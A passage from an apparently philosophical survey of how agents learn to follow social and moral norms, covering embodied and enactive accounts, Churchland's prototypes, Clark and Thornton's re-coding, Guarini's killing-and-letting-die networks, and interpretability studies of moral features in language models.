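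A defender of the dynamical account could borrow Facchin's argument and treat the transcript as part of the environment, a public record that the model uses as a traveller uses a map. This is a fair description of where the history is stored, but it doesn't explain how the model picks out one broken promise from thousands of lines and responds to it as a breach. An equation for a fading internal state doesn't explain that either.

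## The embodied account: norms as skilled response to a situation

The dynamical account leaves open how an agent picks out a broken promise and responds to it as a breach. Embodied theorists answer that an agent with practised bodily skills normally perceives a situation as already calling for a particular action, without first classifying the event and then choosing a response. The agent also has needs, so some situations are better for it than others. On this account, a skilled agent can feel whether it is meeting a norm or missing it.

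Conversational distance is a good example. People stand closer to a friend than to a stranger, and the usual distances differ between cultures. Few people could state their preferred distance in centimetres, and hardly anyone learned it as a number. If a stranger comes too close, most people feel uneasy and step back before thinking about it.

### Ethical behaviour as a skill

In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compare ethical behaviour with driving and chess. They describe five stages of learning. A novice driver follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also listens for an engine that is racing or straining. A competent driver picks a goal, focuses on what is relevant to it, and feels relief or alarm at the outcome. A proficient driver senses immediately that the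 car is going too fast for a bend but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts their foot off the accelerator without having to decide.

A child might likewise start with the rule "never lie", tell a murderer where a friend is hiding, and feel terrible guilt afterwards. The child then allows an exception where the truth would seriously hurt someone, and sometimes regrets that too. With enough experience, the adult lies or tells the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a rule. People learn this largely by feeling regret and satisfaction, so a learner who did not feel them at the right moments would not become an expert.

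Dreyfus and Dreyfus support the claim that experts can do without deliberation with an experiment on the chess master Julio Kaplan. Kaplan added numbers arriving at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and he still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is good evidence that strong play does not need conscious calculation, at least for one player. But an internal representation of good play could have guided his moves without his awareness.

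The theory fits conversational distance less well. It describes learners who start with explicit rules and later stop relying on them, whereas children learn how close to stand without anyone giving them a rule. Critics add that a child could not understand what "never lie" is about without already having some feeling for how people treat one another.

The neuroscientist Francisco Varela adopted much of this view in his 1999 lectures *Ethical Know-How*, but he gave more weight to other people. Gallagher (2024), in *An Adventure in Ethics*, quotes Varela's view that an expert in ethics is just "a full participant in a community". Gallagher complains that Dreyfus's expert might be merely clever, like a skilled criminal, because Dreyfus has no conception of the good. Varela takes his conception from Buddhism, in which the good is compassion, or the reduction of suffering.

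Gallagher also faults Dreyfus for leaving little room for deliberation, which is unfair to the 1991 paper. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a wise expert does deliberate, but about whether an intuition is sound, by retracing how it arose and talking to people who see the case differently.

### Feeling that the distance is wrong

People who step into a lift spread out at once to suitable distances. The philosopher Erik Rietveld uses this example in *Situated normativity* (2008) to introduce the ability to tell better from worse in a particular situation without deliberating. Klaassen, Rietveld and Topal (2009), in *Inviting complementary perspectives on situated normativity in everyday life*, explain this ability with Wittgenstein's idea of directed discontent. An architect looks at a door, feels that something is wrong with it, and corrects the design. The discontent is directed because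 it concerns that door and draws the architect towards an improvement. Unease about a stranger who stands too close is directed in the same sense. The philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty described the distance between a viewer and an object similarly, as "a tension that oscillates around a norm".

Klaassen and colleagues propose that researchers look for the beginnings of directed discontent in the first few hundred milliseconds after an event. However, they deny that neuroscience could reduce the norm to activity in one brain, because a shared practice makes a distance correct, and nobody could tell what a pattern of neural activity meant without knowing that practice. Di Rienzo, who did fieldwork in a movement-science laboratory and a makers' workshop, points out that the physical setting matters too: a cup of coffee at a job interview invites a particular way of picking it up.

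This approach differs from enactivism, which Varela helped to found and which holds that cognition consists in a living agent's active dealings with its world. Rietveld describes agents as attuning themselves to norms that already exist in a community, while enactivists hold that agents create norms by interacting. Sepúlveda-Pedro (2020), in *Levels and Norm-Development*, argues that both views are incomplete, because past interaction leaves a framework that newcomers depend on and further interaction keeps changing it.

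### Distances that nobody chose

Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor sometimes step to the same side, then both to the other, and so on. Both want to get past, but each sidestep keeps them face to face and makes another matching sidestep likely. De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in *Participatory Sense-Making*, use this case to argue that an interaction can sustain itself against the wishes of the people in it. They define a social interaction as one in which at least two autonomous agents regulate their coupling, and the coupling takes on an organisation of its own without destroying any agent's autonomy. People who warm one another at a crowded bus stop are not interacting socially in this sense, because nobody regulates the exchange of heat.

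Stronger evidence comes from a 1985 experiment that De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite, in which mothers and babies interacted over a live video link. When the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the session, the baby became upset. The recorded mother was still expressive, but she no longer responded to what the baby did.

Two people adjusting their distance from each other can produce a result that neither wants. Suppose A prefers to stand 0.5 metres from B, and B prefers 1.1 metres. At a distance of d metres, A steps forward at a speed of k(d − 0.5) and B steps back at a speed of k(1.1 − d), where k measures how strongly they respond to discomfort. The distance stops changing when the two speeds are equal, at d = 0.8. But both speeds are then 0.3k, so A keeps advancing, B keeps retreating, and the pair drifts across the room.

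Preferences can change as well. One enactive account of norms imagines a foreigner who greets strangers in the street, as people do at home, and finds that they look away. The rebuffs feel bad, so the foreigner gradually stops greeting people, perhaps without noticing, which helps maintain the local norm. On this account, norms are fairly stable patterns in how people accommodate one another. They arise from individual reactions but cannot be explained by those reactions alone, because they also depend on how many people behave in each way and who meets whom. People who become aware of a norm can also resist or exploit it, which may change the pattern.

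The distance model behaves similarly if each person's preference shifts a little towards the distances they experience. Each meeting then moves the two people's preferences closer together by equal amounts and leaves their average unchanged. Suppose a newcomer who prefers 0.5 metres joins 49 people who prefer 1.1. If everyone keeps meeting everyone else, the group converges on 1.088 metres, although nobody chose that distance. The newcomer's preference shifts by almost 59 centimetres and the others' by 1.2.

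However, these equations contain no term for a body or a need. A pair of wheeled robots with distance sensors could drift and converge in the same way. Interaction can therefore explain how a shared distance arises, but the claim that norms depend on living bodies needs separate support.

### Toolmaking and the first norms

Some support might come from human evolution. Birch (2021), in *The Skilful Origins of Human Normative Cognition*, proposes that the first norms were norms of technique, such as the right way to strike a flint, and that norms of reciprocity, fairness and kinship later used the same mental capacities. A skilled toolmaker predicts how a strike will sound and how the stone will break, and a mismatch feels wrong and prompts a correction. This reaction is close to directed discontent, but Birch holds that the toolmaker represents the standard internally, which many embodied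 theorists would deny.

Birch links the change to the Late Acheulean, about 700,000 to 250,000 years ago, when hominins made notably symmetrical handaxes. At one site in India, the early and final stages of toolmaking happened in different places, which suggests that different people did them. The person shaping the rough stone could not easily tell which small variations would make it impossible to finish, so a standard technique helped both workers. Teaching then gave people a reason to apply the standard to others, since correcting a learner's bad strike could prevent a serious hand injury. Norms for carving up a carcass after a hunt could have led to fairness, and norms for bartering tools for food could have led to reciprocal exchange.

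The evidence is suggestive. Late Acheulean handaxes from different British sites have distinct shapes that are hard to produce, as we would expect if groups had their own standards. Brain scans of expert toolmakers at work showed activity in a region associated with controlling sequences of actions. In another study, how well people judged technique predicted their success at making Acheulean tools, but not the older, simpler Oldowan ones.

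Birch does not claim that this evidence is compelling, and accepts that the brain studies do not directly test for the internal models the hypothesis requires. Their subjects are also modern people, who already have every kind of norm. The order of events is even harder to establish. One of Birch's nine predictions is that standardised toolmaking will not appear later than norms of ritual, reciprocity, fairness and kinship. But archaeologists would probably find the tools first whichever came first, because favours, unlike stone tools, leave no remains.

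A more practical prediction is that people who feel more ashamed of failing at a skilled task will also feel more ashamed of breaking a social norm, but a general tendency to feel shame could explain that correlation. Rats return favours without making tools, so the hypothesis can only be about norms of reciprocity, not reciprocity itself.

### What simulated partners add

Simulations can test more directly what interaction adds to an agent with a body. In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics*, Candadai, Setzler and colleagues (2019) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce pairs of simulated mobile robots with small neural networks, selecting for complex neural activity, not cooperation. The evolved robots made use of each other, and their neural activity had more dimensions during interaction than was possible in isolation. Tests with unresponsive "ghost"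 partners showed that, under some conditions, the extra complexity depended on having a partner that responded.

In a related comparison, *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports a higher embedding dimension in two-neuron agents that evolved with a partner, measured while they interacted, than in three-neuron agents that evolved and acted alone. The embedding dimension is roughly the number of variables needed to reconstruct a neuron's activity over time. The comparison used the best agent from each of ten evolutionary runs.

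These results are less surprising given that two coupled agents with two neurons each form a four-neuron system, so one agent's activity can reflect variables outside its own network. That is a good reason to study interacting agents together, but it is not evidence about norms, because the agents had no shared standard to break. They also had no needs of their own, since the researchers decided what counted as success.

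### The argument from mattering

Enactivists' views about life suggest an argument that no ordinary artificial network could follow a norm, however well it behaved:

1. An agent follows a norm, and does not merely conform to it, only if meeting the norm matters to the agent.
2. Things can matter only to a living body that must act to keep itself in existence.
3. An artificial neural network has no such body.
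4. So an artificial neural network can conform to norms but cannot follow them.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo call a system precarious if its component processes would run down without the organisation that connects them. A living cell is precarious because its chemical processes sustain one another and stop when the cell falls apart. Food is therefore good for the cell and poison is bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. If a thermostat fails to keep a room at 20 degrees, the people in the room are worse off, but the thermostat is not.

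An agent can plausibly follow a norm only if it matters to the agent, but this does not determine what the norm requires. Standing 1.1 metres away instead of 0.8 makes no difference to anyone's survival, and Klaassen and colleagues hold that a shared practice makes it correct. Norms can even require people to risk their lives. Gallagher reports a related objection from the philosopher Daniel Hutto that enactivism describes how agents operate but not how they ought to.

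An embodied theorist can reply that the practice determines which distance is correct, while a person tries to keep that distance because doing so matters to them. This is reasonable but leaves open what trying requires. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan base standards on function. A heart that does not pump is defective because evolution selected hearts for pumping, even though nothing matters to a heart. Training selects a network's behaviour in a comparable way, so a network could malfunction by a standard that does not depend on its having needs. Function alone is not enough for following a norm, since a honeybee's dance has a function even if the bee never notices a mistake. A functional theorist would add that the agent must be sensitive to mistakes and tend to correct them, and could say that for something to matter to an agent is nothing more than this.

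The account's weakest premise is that things can matter only to a living body. People care about many things besides survival. Enactivists explain this by saying that a person maintains several identities, including social ones. De Jaegher and Di Paolo note that someone who loses a job loses one identity but keeps others. Biological survival alone cannot explain why conversational distance matters to people. But if social identities can also make things matter, enactivists need a further reason to think that only living things can have them.

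Every human social identity rests on a living one, as a defender could point out, but that does not rule out other foundations. Precariousness is not sufficient for mattering either. De Jaegher and Di Paolo count the corridor encounter as precarious and autonomous, yet presumably nothing matters to the encounter itself. It is hard to settle from examples whether a precarious living body is necessary, because the agents that everyone agrees can care about something are all alive. Some enactive modellers think an artificial agent could qualify by maintaining its own identity, without producing its own material parts.

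Current language models lack a precarious living body. A model's weights do not decay when its answers are bad, and its replies do not maintain the hardware it runs on. A robot that must find its charger comes closer to having such a body, but its battery does not build or repair the network that steers it.

The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that current networks have needs like an organism's, but a much weaker reason to deny that they follow norms. No prediction about behaviour follows from it either, because it implies that a network is only conforming even if the network shows all four marks of following.

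### Language models and borrowed norms

To explain behaviour, the embodied account has to predict some difference between agents with bodies and agents without them. If it predicts that agents without bodies will be largely insensitive to norms, language models are strong evidence against it. They cannot feel crowded, yet they can recognise that a man who moves his chair next to a stranger's in an otherwise empty waiting room may be making her uncomfortable, suggest what he should do, and draft an apology. They also routinely, though imperfectly, pick out what is relevant as their context changes, which some enactivists argued a network without a perspective of its own could not do.

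The best reply is that language models borrow their norms from embodied people. People have written a great deal about feeling crowded, slighted or ashamed, and a network trained to predict that writing learns the patterns in their reactions. Someone who had never felt cold could learn from novels when people put on a coat. This explains how a system without a body can do so well, and it preserves the body's role in the origin of human norms. But anyone who gives this reply concedes that an agent doesn't need a body to be sensitive to norms that others have put into words. Borrowing also doesn't rule out that the models follow norms, since children get most of their norms from other people too.

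The reply predicts that language models will handle norms that people write about better than norms that people mostly just enact, such as how long to hold someone's gaze. It also predicts that they will struggle to learn, from reactions alone, a norm unlike anything in human writing. If current models learned unfamiliar norms this way, that would count against the reply but would not refute it, because a defender could say that the models had also acquired from text the general skill of learning norms.

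Networks that have never seen human text would provide a cleaner test. The learners that Weis and colleagues trained had neither human text nor a living body, and they came to cooperate, but only in two-player games with no third party to wrong. Lin and colleagues' learner dealt with a norm about third parties, but the researchers had built that norm into the rest of the population. The strongest evidence against the embodied account would be a group of such networks that developed a standard nobody had given them, extended it to new cases, corrected their own lapses, and penalised members for wronging others even when penalising them brought no gain.

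## Re-coding of inputs: learning the features a norm depends on

The dynamical and embodied accounts explain little about how an agent learns to treat an unpaid loan and a betrayed secret as the same kind of breach. In the second family of explanations, learning changes the agent's internal features until events that call for the same response produce similar internal activity. The philosopher Paul Churchland defended a version of this idea, starting by arguing against stored rules.

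### Three arguments against stored rules

In *Rules*, Churchland (2015) points out that rules need a language to express them, and that only humans have one. Yet an adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile for stealing an infant's food, and will give the food back. Churchland also describes an aunt who lost all her language in a stroke but went on comforting crying children and sharing out pastries fairly. These cases show that an agent can behave well without consulting sentences, but it may still store general knowledge. A chimpanzee could represent whose food is whose without words, and the aunt could have used language to learn what she knew in the decades before her stroke.

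Churchland next argues that experts cannot state their skill. A basketball player can tell a novice to pass to the teammate with the best chance of scoring, but no list of rules explains how to spot that teammate in time. Moral skill seems similar. A congressman who called the Ten Commandments the foundation of morality could name only three of them when a television host asked. But people often have knowledge they cannot state, as native speakers do with grammar. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, adds that a principle might be far too long for conscious reasoning, yet the brain might still represent and process it outside awareness.

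The last argument is that a player who had memorised 10,000 rules could not find the relevant one before the moment passed. Churchland puts the brain's limit at about a hundred cycles a second, so checking all 10,000 at one per cycle would take about 100 seconds. This rules out checking the rules one at a time, but brains work in parallel, as Churchland stresses. A parallel system can test thousands of conditions at once, and if each condition has a response attached, it is reasonable to say that the system applies rules.

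### Judging by closeness to a prototype

Churchland illustrates the alternative to stored rules with a small network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, 80 units in a middle layer and five output cells, one for each emotion. The image already contains the information that a face is happy, but spread over many cells around the mouth and eyebrows. Training adjusts the 327,680 connections to the middle layer until its activity reflects what distinguishes the emotions and almost nothing else.

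The activity of the 80 middle units is a list of 80 numbers, so each face corresponds to a point in an 80-dimensional space. Training rearranges these points so that happy faces lie near one another and far from angry ones. A prototype is a typical case of a category, such as the point at the centre of a cluster. The network classifies a new face as happy if its point is closest to the prototype for happiness.

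Churchland thinks people understand social situations in the same way. A child at school sees Johnny take a banana from the lunch bag next to Michael, and within a second she has classed this as theft and told Johnny off. Seeing it as theft leads her to expect, for example, that the banana is Michael's and that he will be upset. She may be wrong, since Michael could have stolen the banana earlier and Johnny could be taking it back. On this view, moral arguments are mostly about which category a case belongs to. Churchland's example is abortion, where both sides can cite a rule but disagree about whether an early fetus is a person.

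*MoralNet* (Lauer, 2025), a study of how people and networks classify moral content, offers some support for the idea of moral perception. It reports that, in a network trained only on images, final-layer activity aligned with activity in people's visual cortex. However, a model based on the objects in the images also did much better than models based on simple visual features, so the network may have been responding partly to which objects were in view. That would not be enough to classify the banana example, because a theft and a recovery can involve the same boy, bag and fruit. They differ in whether the person taking the banana owns it, which is a relation between two facts.

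### Problems that no single input can solve

In *Trading Spaces* (1997), Andy Clark and the computer scientist Chris Thornton divided learning problems by whether the answer depends on such relations. In a type-1 problem, individual input values predict the answer, so a learner can find the pattern by counting how often each value occurs with each answer. In a type-2 problem, the answer depends on a relation among the inputs, so counting single values may reveal nothing. Re-coding turns a type-2 problem into a type-1 by computing the relation and supplying it as a new input.

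The two strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrate the difference. Suppose that all four combinations of last moves are equally common and a learner knows only one fact about the last round. The table gives the probability that each strategy would now cooperate.

| Known fact | Tit-for-tat cooperates | Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperated | 1/2 | 1/2 |
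| The player defected | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The partner cooperated | 1 | 1/2 |
| The partner defected | 0 | 1/2 |
| The two moves matched | 1/2 | 1 |
| The two moves differed | 1/2 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat is a type-1 problem because the partner's last move perfectly predicts the correct next move. For win-stay, lose-shift, neither player's last move is predictive by itself, but the feature "we made the same move" predicts the correct next move perfectly.

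A network without a hidden layer cannot compute that feature. Write cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and let x be the player's last move and y the partner's. A single unit cooperates when ax + cy + b is above 0, for some weights a and c and some constant b. Win-stay, lose-shift imposes four conditions on these numbers:

1. After mutual defection it cooperates, so b > 0.
2. After mutual cooperation it cooperates, so a + c + b > 0.
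3. After cooperating against a defector it defects, so a + b ≤ 0.
4. After defecting against a cooperator it defects, so c + b ≤ 0.

Adding conditions 1 and 2 gives a + c + 2b > 0, while adding conditions 3 and 4 gives a + c + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem. The first, u = max(0, x + y − 1), is 1 only if both players cooperated, and the second, v = max(0, 1 − x − y), is 1 only if both defected.

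| x | y | u | v | u + v | Win-stay, lose-shift now plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | cooperate |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | defect |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | defect |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | cooperate |

The output unit now only has to cooperate when u + v is above 1/2.

The same example shows why prototypes depend on re-coding. In the original inputs, the cases that call for cooperation are (1, 1) and (0, 0), and those that call for defection are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs have their centre at (½, ½), so the two prototypes coincide and the agent cannot decide by which one is closer. In terms of u and v, the centre for cooperation is still (½, ½), but both defection cases move to (0, 0), and every case is then closest to the correct prototype. Closeness to a prototype therefore explains a judgement only after the agent has learned a space in which cases are closest to the correct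 prototype, and learning that space is the difficult part.

Whether a strategy needs re-coding also depends on how the agent acts. An agent might choose between repeating and changing its last move, instead of between cooperating and defecting. Win-stay, lose-shift then becomes a type-1 problem, because the agent repeats its move exactly when its partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat becomes the type-2 problem, since repeating is right only when the two players' last moves matched. An animal that keeps doing the same thing until it goes badly could therefore play win-stay, lose-shift without learning any relation between the moves. Theorists of embodied cognition can fairly say that the animal's way of acting does the re-coding here.

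### Judging a third party

An onlooker judging how a donor treats a recipient may need to consider both what the donor did and what reputation the recipient had. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compares four norms for making this judgement.

| Donor's action | Recipient's reputation | Image score | Simple standing | Shunning | Stern judging |
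|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | good | good | good | good | good |
| refuses | good | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| helps | bad | good | good | bad | bad |
| refuses | bad | bad | good | bad | good |

Under image score, the verdict depends only on the donor's action. Simple standing and shunning also use the recipient's reputation, but a single unit can still compute either norm. Under simple standing, the verdict is good if the donor helped or the recipient was bad, and under shunning, it is good if the donor helped and the recipient was good. Under stern judging, the verdict is good exactly when the action matches the reputation, meaning that the donor helped a good recipient or refused to help a bad one. If all four combinations of action and reputation are equally common, knowing only one of the two leaves the chance of a good verdict at one half. Stern judging has the same pattern as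 win-stay, lose-shift, and the same two hidden units would compute it.

An agent can play tit-for-tat without re-coding its inputs, but it needs re-coding to apply stern judging. This is due to the particular norm and not the presence of a third party, since an agent can judge third parties by image score without re-coding.

The difference can matter to a group, because under image score anyone who refuses to help a cheat gets a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues simulated populations in which everyone shared one opinion of each member and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Average cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image score and 24% under shunning. But stern judging depends heavily on members agreeing about each other's reputations. When members formed private opinions, a similar norm produced almost no cooperation.

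Pires and colleagues also asked 21 language models to judge donors in 43,200 short scenarios, each of which specified the model's existing opinion of the recipient. All the models except Llama 2 7B, which is small and early, generally judged donors favorably for helping good recipients and unfavorably for refusing them. Judgments varied more when the recipient was bad, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image score towards simple standing, making more use of the recipient's reputation.

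This trend is consistent with norms being harder to learn when they have more conditions, but difficulty can hardly explain why stern judging was so rare, because two hidden units are enough for it. The models may instead have learned from human writing that helping an undeserving person is kind. When Pires and colleagues told several of the models to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image score, which suggests that they associated cooperation with rewarding help regardless of who receives it.

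### Guarini's networks for killing and letting die

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that people can tell right from wrong without any general moral principles, a view called particularism. He suggested that neural networks might show how this is possible, since they learn from cases. Marcello Guarini tested this suggestion with a small recurrent network in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013). The network receives descriptions such as "Jill kills Jack to make money" one phrase at a time. In each description, one person kills another or allows them to die, and most descriptions include motives or consequences. The network has eight input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which should give 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

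Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training worked much better when the network received a target verdict after each phrase than when it received one only at the end, and some networks learned only with the intermediate verdicts. This fits Clark and Thornton's point about type-2 problems. A set of inputs can be re-coded in endlessly many ways, so learners often need help, such as a sequence of easier problems.

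Guarini was especially interested in an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In it, someone kidnaps you and connects your body to a sick violinist, who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this with pregnancy after rape. Some people judge the two cases differently at first, because they regard disconnecting as letting die and abortion as killing, but then find them so similar that they change their minds. Guarini trained the network to make the initial distinction. It learned to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, and killing for the same purpose as impermissible. For each kind of case, Guarini trained it on four examples and tested it on 33, and it classified all of them as intended.

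The hidden activity was less clear-cut. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden of nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network judged this impermissible, but its hidden activity was closer to that of the permissible cases. Guarini measured closeness by Mahalanobis distance, the distance from a cluster's centre, adjusted for its spread in each direction. Guarini suggests that something similar happens in people who come to find Thomson's comparison compelling.

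This result is awkward for the simplest version of prototype theory, because the verdict did not match that of the nearest cluster. The connections from the hidden units to the output gave killing more weight than the hidden layer had given it. A defender of the theory could instead measure distance only along the direction in which the cases varied most, where this case did fall on the impermissible side. But the defender would need a reason independent of the verdicts to prefer that measure.

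Guarini also argues that the network used principles. It classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence given, as impermissible, although its training included no cases of that kind. When a meaningless input replaced the action in a case where someone gained freedom from an imposed burden, the network classified the case as permissible. Guarini concludes that killing counts against an act and gaining freedom counts in its favour, and that either can outweigh the other. He calls these standards contributory because each fixes whether a feature counts for or against an act, but not the final verdict. The standards describe how the network's weights work, though they never appear in its output.

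This is a good reply to Dancy for this network, but it makes the network weaker evidence for re-coding. If each feature always counted in the same direction and by the same amount, a single unit could add up the contributions, and the moral part of the task would be a type-1 problem. Guarini allows that one feature may strengthen or weaken another, but had not determined whether this happened. The network needed 24 hidden units to train reliably, but this may have been mainly to remember earlier phrases.

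Stern judging shows that contributory standards are not the only alternative to particularism. Helping counts in a donor's favour when the recipient is good and against the donor when the recipient is bad. This variation follows from a short, general, relational principle, "treat people as their reputation deserves", although a particularist might take it as evidence that no principle is at work.

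The network was also limited because Guarini had already sorted its inputs. It received "in self-defence" as a ready-made input, so it did not have to recognise self-defence in a fight. Guarini points out that it could not detect what rape and enslavement have in common unless their descriptions included a shared feature. A person who learns the concept of autonomy can see at once that both violate it, but the network would need new inputs and more training.

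### How easily networks find the features, and what they find instead

Clark and Thornton doubted that unaided learners could reliably find the right re-coding among so many possibilities. Deep networks do better than this suggests because training improves a re-coding gradually instead of testing complete ones in turn. For example, a hidden unit might start by computing max(0, x + y − ½), where x and y are the two players' moves, with 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. It gives 1.5 after mutual cooperation, 0 after mutual defection and 0.5 after either mismatch. Its average output is therefore 0.75 when the moves match and 0.5 when they differ, and training can build on this small difference step by step. Without the non-linear step, the two averages would be equal for any starting weights, so training would have no such difference to build on.

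This supports the re-coding account, at least for relations between a few facts. If a norm depended on whether an even number of ten facts were true, knowing any nine of them would not help predict what the norm required, and a random unit would usually provide a much weaker clue than it does with a few facts, but few norms are like that. A hidden layer also does not guarantee success, since a learner's reward may not favour using the relation.

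Most norms do have partial clues, but these can reduce how much a network gains in training from learning the full relation. Suppose a network learns by imitating a win-stay, lose-shift player, and 94% of the player's moves follow mutual cooperation, with 2% following each of the other three outcomes. A network that copies the partner's last move will match the player 96% of the time, so learning the full relation would correct only the remaining 4%.

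*Moral Stories* (2020) tested whether language classifiers could decide if an action was moral. They were 98–99% accurate when given only the action and its consequences. The crowd workers who wrote the stories had tended to give good actions pleasant consequences and bad actions unpleasant ones, so a classifier could succeed by detecting which consequences sounded pleasant. That shortcut would fail on a kind act that ended badly. Testing on new stories from the same writers cannot reveal the shortcut, because those stories contain the same correlation. A researcher has to use test cases where the shortcut and the norm give different answers, or look inside the network.

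### Finding a feature and showing that the network uses it

Probing is one way to look inside a network. A researcher records its hidden activity in many cases and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact from that activity, such as whether the two players' moves matched. If the probe succeeds on new cases, the activity contains that information in an easily extracted form.

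A probe can succeed even if the network has not learned the feature. For example, a probe can identify every matching pair from x, y and the untrained unit described above. A probe can also succeed when the network does not use the feature. A hidden unit could record matches perfectly but have a connection weight of zero to the output. A probe would read the matches without error, but deleting the unit would not change the network's behavior.

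Intervention is the stronger test. The researcher changes the suspected feature, keeps the input the same and checks whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the network for win-stay, lose-shift, setting u to 1 after a mismatch should make it cooperate. The researcher also needs to compare the result with the effect of changing other parts of the network, because disturbing almost any part may change the output. A failed intervention does not rule the feature out, since the network might hold the same information somewhere else.

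Several studies have found moral features in language models, but the strength of their evidence varies. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral concepts form separable patterns in the models' activity, and that shifting the activity along a concept's direction changes the models' moral answers. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), removing the direction for one moral concept hurt performance on text about that concept more than on text about others, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The study did not test random directions for comparison and describes these interventions as preliminary, so its evidence mainly concerns what a probe can read from the model's activity.

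The most careful test so far of whether such features are specifically moral is in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026), which used 227 pairs of short phrases with 14 open models. The phrases in each pair differed by only a few words, as with comforting and mocking a crying child. The difference was moral in 80 pairs and concerned prudence, manners, taste or evidence in 107. The other 40 pairs did not concern anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the categories checked the pairs. The models then completed each phrase with a judgement, with and without the word "morally" in the prompt.

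Liga and colleagues tested attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier words, by copying a head's output from one phrase of a pair into the other and measuring how far the model's judgement moved. In each model they studied ten heads that an earlier search had identified as moral. These heads mattered about as much for other norms as for moral ones. The ratio of their share of the total effect on moral pairs to their share on the other normative pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On separate everyday scenarios, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' judgements of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37–39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by only 1–3%.

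The models distinguished moral matters from the rest. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category 81–92% of the time, and Liga and colleagues could read the category from the models' hidden activity. But the models' verdicts depended on it only slightly. Removing the direction that carried the category weakened the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs by 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested.

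Liga and colleagues examined other features, which a separate network had extracted from the models' activity, chosen because they distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Most of these features responded mainly to the word "morally" at the end of the prompt and much less to what the phrase described. A researcher who compared only moral and neutral prompts could easily have mistaken them for moral understanding.

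These results support the claim that language models re-code descriptions into general evaluative features and use those features. They are evidence against the idea that moral verdicts come from a separate moral mechanism. Churchland's theory does not require such a mechanism, because a network could recognise theft and rudeness by different prototypes and then evaluate both in a shared stage. The interventions concern judgements about described conduct, so they do not show which features a model uses when it decides what to do itself.

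### From recognising a breach to acting on it

Two agents can detect the same feature and respond to it differently. A store detective and a shoplifter, for example, may be equally quick to notice that someone has slipped a watch into a pocket. Similarly, if the output unit of the small win-stay, lose-shift network cooperates when u + v is below 1/2 instead of above it, the network still detects every match but defects after each one. Studying u and v alone could not reveal whether the network cooperates or defects after a match.

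Churchland says that an interpretation triggers a response in the context of the person's character, and that this character is also stored in the connections, which run all the way to the muscles. This is a plausible account of where the tendency to act is stored, but it doesn't explain why learning would connect "theft" to telling Johnny off rather than to joining in. Clark and Thornton's distinction doesn't explain this either, since it concerns how hard an answer is to learn once something has determined which answer is right.

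The gap also appears in language models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that, in the one model tested causally, the decision to refuse a request depended on a narrow signal of harm and made little use of the wider moral information behind the model's moral judgements. Being able to state what one recognises is a further ability, which the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith explains by representational redescription.

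In two-player games, reward can teach a player to respond to the features it recognises. A player who recognises a defection and withholds the next favour may earn more in the long run, so training can reinforce that response. An onlooker usually gains nothing directly from punishing someone who cheated a stranger. She could learn to recognise the cheating perfectly and still have no reason to act on it, unless she cares about the victim or other people react to what she does.

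## Re-coding of knowledge: from doing to saying

Karmiloff-Smith studied what happens to a skill after someone has mastered it. In one of her examples, a pianist who can only just play a piece all the way through may manage to play it louder or softer, but can change little else. Later, the pianist can start from any point, add subtle emphases and improvise. Karmiloff-Smith (1994), in *Précis of Beyond modularity*, calls the process behind such changes representational redescription. It turns information in a mind into knowledge that the mind can use more and more explicitly.

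Re-coding of inputs makes a skill possible, while re-coding of knowledge, also called redescription, rewrites a working skill in a form that the agent can inspect, transfer or state. After redescription, someone who returns favours out of habit might be able to say that she does, wonder whether she should, and make an exception for a friend who is ill.

### From skill to statement

*Cascade-Correlation as a Model of Representational Redescription* (Brook, 1998) sets out the levels of the theory. At the implicit level (I), the knowledge works only inside the procedure that uses it. At the next level (E1), the person can use parts of it more flexibly but still cannot put it into words. At the highest level (E2/3), the knowledge is conscious and the person may be able to state it. A new level does not replace the earlier ones, so a fluent habit and a statement of it can coexist.

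Karmiloff-Smith's best-known evidence comes from children learning French, in which "un mouchoir" can mean either "a handkerchief" or "one handkerchief". *Representational Redescription* (McClelland, 2021) describes how their use of the phrase changes. Young children use it correctly for both meanings. Later, a child may say "un de mouchoir" when she means exactly one, which is not correct French. She has apparently noticed that "un" has two meanings and is marking the difference. Later still, she drops the extra word and speaks as she did at first, but Karmiloff-Smith holds that her correct speech now rests on "qualitatively different representations".

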